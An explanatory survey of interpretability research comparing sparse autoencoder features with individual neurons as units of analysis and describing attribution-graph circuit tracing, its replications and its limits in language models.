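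The features an SAE does find may also differ from the ones the model uses, because the training objective rewards short descriptions whether or not they are correct. The best-documented case is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a model has one direction, (1, 0), for words that start with L and another, (0, 1), for lions. The word "lion" has both properties, so its activation is (1, 1). An SAE with these two entries reconstructs the activation exactly and incurs a penalty of 2λ. It could reconstruct the activation equally well with a single entry along (0.71, 0.71), in an amount of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ.

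Training therefore favours a "lion" entry that has absorbed the information that the word starts with L. The entry for words that start with L is still active on "lamp" and "ladder" but not on "lion". Its label looks correct because it is based on passages where the entry is active. Anyone who used such an entry as a detector would miss cases without any warning.

A related problem arises when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A better optimiser or more text of the same kind would not help.

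Features can also split into more specific ones. Paulo and Belrose recount that a larger SAE may replace one feature of a smaller SAE with several, and that a second SAE, trained on the first one's dictionary, can break features down further. The number of features in a model, and therefore any estimate of coverage, depends partly on how finely somebody divides them. Amodei's guess that even a small model may hold a billion features has no definite meaning until someone says how specific a feature has to be.

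### Different random starts give different features

Paulo and Belrose tested whether an SAE gives the same result twice. They trained SAEs on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random numbers that training started from. Features have no natural order, so the same feature can have a different number in each SAE. A feature for percent signs was number 14,931 in one and number 5,456 in another. To compare the SAEs, the researchers first matched their features using an algorithm that finds the pairing with the greatest average similarity.

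Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two features counted as shared if they were paired by both their encoder directions and their decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

On one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each had 42 percent of their features in common. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each had 30 percent in common. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of each SAE's features had no counterpart in the other eight.

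The unshared features were harder to label on average, but many had good labels. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a label score of 0.87. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A clear label therefore doesn't prove that another SAE would find the same feature, and any single SAE probably misses interpretable features that an SAE with a different initialization would have found.

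Some of this instability depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with a penalty had found more than 90 percent of features shared in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not an inventory of the features the model "truly" uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still finds that SAEs can function well without reproducible features.

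### What SAEs have been useful for

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did better than classifiers restricted to a few SAE features. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. By the end of the year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a wider shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models to problems on which researchers could measure progress directly.

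The result is less damaging to SAEs than it may sound, because a probe learns from labelled examples of the concept, whereas an SAE has to divide up the activations before anyone specifies the task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued later in 2025 that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. *BehaviorBox* uses an SAE for this kind of discovery. The SAE takes in representations of words and the probabilities that language models give those words, and finds specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another.

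Designs have also improved. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in 2025, use nested dictionaries. The smaller ones must reconstruct the activation on their own, which makes it harder for specific features to absorb general ones. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), working on image models, made features more stable by restricting their directions to blends of real activations. With both designs, the researcher still has to choose how many features to look for.

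### A new reading of the cat-and-car neuron

The case for SAEs rested on the belief that neurons are unreadable. The most famous evidence for that belief was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The neuron, 4e:55, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says that he and others misread it, and that it detects a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts. He makes this claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

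The error came partly from the tools. Researchers used to study such neurons through feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an artificial image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) explains that the training data contained so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made the program stay closer to how real images activate the neuron, and also looked for what suppressed it most. Fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activated the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

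A second well-known example came from *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that Cammarata wrote with Olah and others, which described a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored the car there for later neurons to recover. According to Leiphone, the new analysis finds that the "dog" neurons respond to objects that face the camera and have two symmetrical sides, and that the signal then passes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network reads the combination of neurons that supposedly stored the car, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this type.

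He also retrained InceptionV1 with standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new one. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size, though the smaller ones used coarser categories. For example, a small network might use a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a large network has separate neurons for them.

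In the most direct test of superposition, Leiphone reports, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under superposition, the ten neurons should have had unrelated features packed together. Instead, all ten were readable, and each covered more than the earlier neurons had. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle. When his team applied SAEs, the features they produced responded to a range of images several times broader than the neurons did, so at least some of what SAEs appear to untangle may be a product of the method.

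These results are good evidence about InceptionV1, but they don't hold for every image model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, another early image classifier, and compared its neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons accounted for less of the network's function and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is old, so the architectural faults that Cammarata describes may also explain this result.

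### From images to language models

Neurons in recent language models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons in early networks. A common design computes two weighted sums of the input x, a gate g·x and a second sum u·x, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. If the gate is 3 and the second sum is 2, the activation is about 2.86 × 2 = 5.7. If the second sum is −2, the activation is −5.7. If the gate is −3, SiLU gives only −0.14, so the activation is close to zero for either second sum. The neuron then multiplies its activation a by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations push the output in opposite directions and can have different meanings, so Cammarata counts them separately, as the neuron's two poles.

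In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had people rate how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer language model were, from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. That result helped persuade the field to use SAEs.

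The 1.7 and 90 percent figures come from different models, much better tools and different standards, so the rise between them does not measure how much more readable models have become. Cammarata says the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He also notes that his tool looked only at earlier text, so it reported unrelated jobs for that neuron when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

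He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step in its development makes sense.

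Leiphone illustrates that explanation with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and ends up responding to broccoli. The obvious weakness is that one can connect almost any two subjects with enough intermediate steps. A record of the neuron at successive stages of training is much stronger evidence than a story made up afterwards, and Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow in this way. But even if its history makes sense, a pole that responds to both flowers and broccoli is still awkward to put on a map.

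### Objections to the essay

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's interview with Cammarata and several critical replies the magazine reported. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the leading models is understood, and that the essay gives the public a false impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

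Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent probably differ so much because they measure different things. A person can know what most neurons respond to and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, every transistor's job was clear, since each one is a switch, but knowing this didn't help find the arithmetic unit. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

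Another reply concerns the texts the labels are based on. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers originally wanted interpretability to help anticipate what models would do in new and unexpected situations. If so, a label that works on a large sample of ordinary text may still be wrong in the situations where people need it.

### The companion paper and the first outside tests

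Goodfire published the technical results on 10 November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

The team first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. On every token, they silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss, its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9 percent. They then grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

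Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the team tested whether the descriptions could predict the neurons' activations. A judge with only the description could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since most random passages are unrelated to what the neuron responds to. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions capture more than the examples behind them.

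An outside group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) has since repeated the silencing experiment on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

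The group also found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert, a part of each layer that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, and it needed only 12 percent when all of them were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. These results do not refute the claim that neurons are sparse, but they weaken the inference that sparse neurons are readable. Nobody can read 286,000 entries for one token, however good the labels. The group has promised to test the 90 percent estimate but has not yet published the test.

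Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used the J-lens to study what neurons contribute. The J-lens translates a vector into the words it would make a model more likely to say. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is evidence against superposition because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w. If two unrelated features shared that vector, the neuron should usually push the output toward both. However, the test covers only concepts that the J-lens can put into words.

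They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, and that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

Some of the evidence for neurons predates the essay. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained probes that could use only a few neurons. Many features appeared to share combinations of neurons in the early layers, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that describing such computations takes about as many neurons as it does SAE features.

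### What evidence would separate the two views

Polysemantic neurons cannot settle the argument, because superposition is only one possible cause of them. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. The simplest is a rotation. Suppose a network with two neurons stores two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons, so nothing is in superposition. Conversely, Cammarata's retrained image models show that superposition is not inevitable when neurons are scarce, but they do not show that language models do without it.

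The two sides may also be describing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. She also notes that a method from Goodfire for dividing a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, researchers could read MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need SAEs or something similar for the residual stream that connects them.

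Training the same network several times from different random starts could help show why concepts share a neuron. If networks put unrelated features in the same neuron merely because those features rarely occur together, many groupings are about equally good, so the concepts that share a neuron should differ from run to run. If neurons instead grow by recursive generalization, related concepts should consistently share a neuron across runs.

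The 90 percent estimate also needs a control. Labellers could judge some sets of passages that activate one pole and some that a program has mixed from several, without knowing which is which. If they found "one main job" in most of the mixed sets too, the estimate would be little evidence that individual poles have one main job.

A third approach is to build a model in which the right answer is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLPs allow only a few neurons to be active at once (eight in the main version). Its neurons are highly readable, with an automated score of 0.866, so researchers can check whether an SAE or another method recovers them. The paper also traces how compression produces polysemanticity in this model. The compressed image network did not behave that way. Finding out why would help resolve the dispute more than another audit of finished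 models.

### Whether a map has to wait

fMRI became useful without an answer to the equivalent question, since nobody thinks that the brain computes in voxels. For a map of which parts take part in a task, it matters more that the units are stable and that everyone uses the same ones.

The choice of unit matters much more for proving that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose recount that some researchers hoped a complete list of features would let them check that a model will never lie. A list that changes with the random start cannot support such a conclusion, and neither can a list of neurons while their combinations are poorly understood. The large laboratories have largely stopped waiting for complete lists. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which used to focus mainly on decomposing models into parts, now gives more attention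 to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

### Comparing the two units on the five requirements

Neurons describe an MLP exactly because they are its own units, whereas an SAE loses part of every activation. But attention and the residual stream have no neurons in this sense, so a map built only from neurons leaves out the movement of information between positions in the text. An SAE can work on activations from any part of the network.

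Bricken and colleagues scored SAE features and neurons on the same scale in their one-layer model and found the features much easier to read. Recent results are far more favourable to neurons, but they come from other models and other tests, so they do not show which unit is easier to read in a current model. SAEs leave fewer units to examine, with fewer than 300 features active per token at one location inside Claude 3 Sonnet, but a map of the whole model would need SAEs at many locations.

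Neurons have better causal support than learned features because a researcher can silence or amplify a neuron without replacing the model's activations with an approximation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering a model with the vectors its neurons add works about as well as trained methods and requires no training or labelled examples. SAE features can also steer models, as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed, but any error in the dictionary carries over into the experiment.

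Neurons and learned features differ most in repeatability. Everyone who studies a given model has the same neurons, numbered the same way, while two SAEs may share fewer than half of their features. The neurons' labels can still vary, and the advantage doesn't carry over to a newly trained network, which has new neurons.

The evidence for both features and neurons is weakest on prediction for new inputs. In an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not help another model predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour. Tigges and colleagues showed that neuron descriptions can predict neurons, but this does not establish that they can predict the model's behaviour. When Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, they did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers that used labelled examples. SAEs failed a similar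 test in 2025.

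## Tracing computations from input to output

To explain how features or neurons combine to produce an answer, researchers look for circuits, connected sets of parts that carry out a computation. The older way to find a circuit is to intervene on components one at a time. Anthropic's March 2025 tracing method instead estimates the connections among the features active on a prompt all at once. Researchers then check the result with interventions.

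### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard intervention for finding circuits. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". A researcher runs the Dallas prompt again but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the Oakland prompt. If the model now favours "Sacramento", that component carries information about the city or its state. Repeating this for every component at every token position maps where the information travels.

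Each such test needs its own run of the model. Researchers can instead use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each component. These estimates are faster but less accurate, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *circuit-tracer*. Patching also reveals little about what a component does. According to Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in *Circuit Tracing*, automated searches of this kind find the important components without interpreting them. They also cite Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour can depend heavily on seemingly minor details of how researchers remove the other components.

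### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then replace every MLP with the transcoder to form a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. The 50 percent figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

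The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to any single answer. The team therefore builds a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error node that supplies whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position reads from every other) and the scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output, but this is not evidence that the features are right because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error nodes make up for everything the transcoder fails to capture.

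Freezing makes the connections simple to calculate, because the input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = a × w

where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of all the direct paths from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. To take invented numbers, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a path of strength 0.6 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 1.2. If a "state" feature contributes 0.3 and an error node −0.1, the total input to the Texas feature is 1.4, and the feature becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The attribution graph is the diagram of all these contributions, from the tokens of the prompt to the candidates for the next token.

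Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the contributions and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the table of rescaled contributions, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where the first term counts direct connections, the second counts paths of two steps, and so on. If the output gets 60 percent of its input from Texas and 40 percent directly from Dallas, and Texas gets half of its input from Dallas, then the influence of Dallas on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The program keeps the most influential nodes. This usually removes nine tenths of them, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

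A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so a researcher reads the texts that activate each feature, labels it and groups features that play the same role. In a prompt about an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the letter D mattered for the acronym, so the team merged the three features into one "supernode". The team tried to automate the grouping, but no automated method covered all the cases.

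Finally, she changes a group of features in the original model to see whether the other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In their introductory example, they tested whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas before it names the state's capital, or has memorised the answer.

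In the graph for this prompt, the "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate a group related to Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model name a capital city. Both groups then raise the probability of "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features that promote that word. The "Dallas" features also connect directly to the "say Austin" features, so the model seems to take the two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

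To test this, the team inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to −2 times their original activation. In other runs, it inhibited the Texas group and activated features taken from a similar prompt about another place. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the probabilities of the next word after each change:

| Change | Most likely next word |
|---|---|
| None | Austin, 98% |
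| Inhibit "Dallas" | Albany, 34%; Sacramento, 33% |
| Inhibit "state" | Austin, 91% |
| Inhibit "capital" | Texas, 66% |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Texas, 76% |
| Replace Texas with California | Sacramento, 97% |
| Replace Texas with Georgia | Atlanta, 78% |
| Replace Texas with British Columbia | Victoria, 92% |
| Replace Texas with China | Beijing, 66% |
| Replace Texas with the Byzantine Empire | Constantinople, 93% |

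The replacements are better evidence than the inhibitions. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but it is hard to see why it would output "Constantinople" unless later layers used the Texas group to determine which place's capital to name. The match is weaker for places outside the United States, though. The team set the California and Georgia features to twice their original strength, but those for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire needed eight times. The inhibitions also push features below zero, which never happens in normal use.

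Lindsey and colleagues held the layers before a chosen point at their altered values, so effects on features before that point had to agree with the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the output to check the graph.

The graph still leaves out much of the computation. Because it takes the attention patterns as given, it can't explain why information moved from "Dallas" to the last position. Its "Texas" box merges features with different meanings, including one for law and government in the state. The simplified diagram also omits a late-layer feature that lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence.

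### Prompts that the graphs do not explain

The Dallas example is one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their published cases are a biased sample. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Results varied even within one kind of task. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the second line with "habit". But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

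Many of the failures involve attention. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally", and a later sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but misses the interesting step, in which the model looks for a word that followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

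In other cases the error nodes dominate. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap for safety work because a transcoder is likely to reconstruct unusual inputs badly.

The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but the names of well-known people suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not contain these features, so the team found them by comparing that question with one about an invented Michael Batkin.

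### The replication by several groups

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post on their attempts to repeat and extend this work. It appeared on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features of language models. Fellows at Anthropic had released a free version of the method for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI had written its own version, and Goodfire had used another to study how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons.

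These versions reproduced many of the original findings and gave generally sensible graphs, though some parts were missing or unreadable. In the Dallas example, Hanna and colleagues found Texas features in Gemma-2-2B, and the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44 percent. When they inhibited these features and amplified California features, "Austin" fell to 9 percent and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30 percent. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) showed that visitors to Neuronpedia can run similar tests from a browser.

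However, the models were small, so their behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's. Computing time is one obstacle to using larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,800 hours.

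The joint post describes three main problems. The first two, which were already familiar, are that error nodes often block the trace and that each graph covers only one prompt. The third is that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. For example, other researchers had found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Attribution graphs instead show addition as a large set of lookup features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. In March, Ameisen and colleagues had thought the two accounts were broadly compatible. Even if they are, someone who saw only the lookup features could easily miss the simpler rule behind them.

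The groups also compared transcoder designs by replacement score, the share of the influence from prompt to output that passes only through features, not error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than separate ones for each layer, though not dramatically. Matching the original model's output more closely did not necessarily raise the score. On GPT-2, further training reduced the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the output probabilities of the original model and its replacement, from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Progress since then looks gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a gain of 0.04 in replacement score from letting the number of active features vary between layers.

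It is also unclear whether tracing needs transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat the model's own neurons on all their measures. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that replacement models built from the strongest neurons matched the original's output probabilities substantially better than transcoders did. Its subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". The two comparisons used different models and prepared the neurons differently, so they don't settle the question, but a graph made of neurons would not require training a transcoder.

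The joint post contains no open disagreement about the value of the method, but its parts differ in emphasis. In the introduction, Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath argue that existing tools are good enough to answer many important questions and that the field should use them more. In the final part, Nanda and Lindsey list ways to come up with hypotheses that take less effort, such as reading the model's written reasoning, running many probes automatically or asking a language model to guess the causal graph. They propose measuring how long researchers take to reach a correct explanation with each tool. Without such a comparison, the case for attribution graphs rests on examples in which users learned something from them that they say they would not have guessed.

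### Adding attention to the graph

Attention is difficult to trace because it depends on two positions at once. The score that determines how much one position reads from another is

S = xᵀMy

where x and y are the vectors at the two positions and M is a fixed matrix. If x is a sum of features uᵢ in amounts aᵢ, and y is a sum of features vⱼ in amounts bⱼ, then

S = Σ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀMvⱼ)

with one term for every pair of features. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important pair would be "this word is Aunt" at the end of the text and "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the attention heads behind such copying in these terms, and the company later added a way to decompose attention to its attribution graphs, which it presented in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

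OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, also replaces the attention layers. Its complete replacement models combine transcoders with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which uses many small attention units, only a few active at a time. In an early test, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the MLP and attention layers of a two-layer transformer and obtained a clear graph of the "Aunt Sally" kind of copying, but the model was too limited to show much else. By April 2026, Neuronpedia could draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including for the Dallas prompt, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). Selecting an attention unit shows the features, and pairs of features, that made it read from a given position. Replacing attention fills the largest gap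 in the original graphs, but it requires a second set of learned parts with their own reconstruction errors.

### Changing the model instead of the tool

A different approach is to make the model easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its attention used fewer connections. Across ten attribution graphs, 16 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than in the original model accounted for 90 percent of the effects that pass through attention.

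OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers apply the idea to the whole network. Training forces most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This makes circuits simpler, and a researcher can follow the real weights from neuron to neuron without a transcoder, error nodes or frozen attention. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are trying to explain individual weights. They set one weight to zero, look for the texts on which the output changes most, and aim to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters.

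Weight-sparse circuits require training a new model, and they describe that model rather than a chatbot in use. Setting most weights to zero also leaves a network of a given size with fewer numbers in which to store what it learns. The model that OpenAI and Neuronpedia released for browsing handles only Python code. Lin and colleagues had to adapt their tools to it because the usual automatic labels were as vague as "snippets of code", and they caution that their release is not yet fully validated. For now, weight-sparse models are more useful for learning what a clean circuit looks like than for examining a leading model.

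### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph records one run of the model. The joint post compares it to an execution trace, a log of the steps a program takes on a single input. Such a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general.

Comparing graphs is hard because different features can do the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific features. Two graphs may therefore have no features in common even if the model used the same mechanism both times.

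One way to get beyond single prompts is to use the connections between features that do not depend on the prompt. If D is the sum of the vectors that feature s writes before feature t reads the residual stream, and E is the vector that t reads, the fixed connection between them is V = D·E. With millions of features, however, almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. To reduce it, they weight each connection by how active the two features are at the same time:

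W = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

Two features with a strong connection of 5 get a weight of 0 if they are never active together. If the connection is only 1, but s has an activation of 2 whenever t is active, the weight is 2. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this weighting removed many unrelated connections. But it also removes real connections in which one feature always prevents another from becoming active, since the two are never active together. The calculation leaves out connections through attention as well.

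The team had more success with a narrow task. It ran Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features for numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This worked partly because the researchers could plot each feature over all the problems, which nobody can do for refusals or planning.

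Michael Kenney's Circuit-Motifs tool, which Lin and colleagues describe, compares graphs by their shape, using a technique from systems biology that looks for small, recurring wiring patterns. It can compare graphs that have no features in common, but graphs with the same pattern do not necessarily share a function. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) ends the graph at a probe's score instead of at a word, so that the graph traces how a concept becomes detectable. Each of those graphs still covers one prompt. Hanna and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it was still unknown how to combine several circuits into an account of a task.

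### Rating circuit tracing on the five requirements

These graphs cover only a small part of what a model does. Each graph accounts for one next token, and in August 2025 Neuronpedia limited prompts to 64 tokens. The transcoder for Haiku also had a reconstruction error of about 22 percent, by Ameisen and colleagues' measure.

Experts can read the graphs with practice. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, the main mechanism can become apparent within ten minutes and the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. The feature labels are less reliable than this speed suggests. In the addition study, the team at first mistook a feature for 6 + 9 for one representing sums ending in 5, and noticed the error only because it could check every problem.

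The method's main strength is that interventions on the model support its causal claims, at least over short distances. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. When the team perturbed both the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew in later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Individual predictions can also be slightly off. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

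The Dallas result is encouraging evidence of repeatability, since different people found the same intermediate step in models from two companies. But they all used the same method, so the method itself could have produced the agreement. Like SAEs, transcoders start training from random numbers, and researchers group the features by hand, so two teams could draw different graphs for the same prompt and model.

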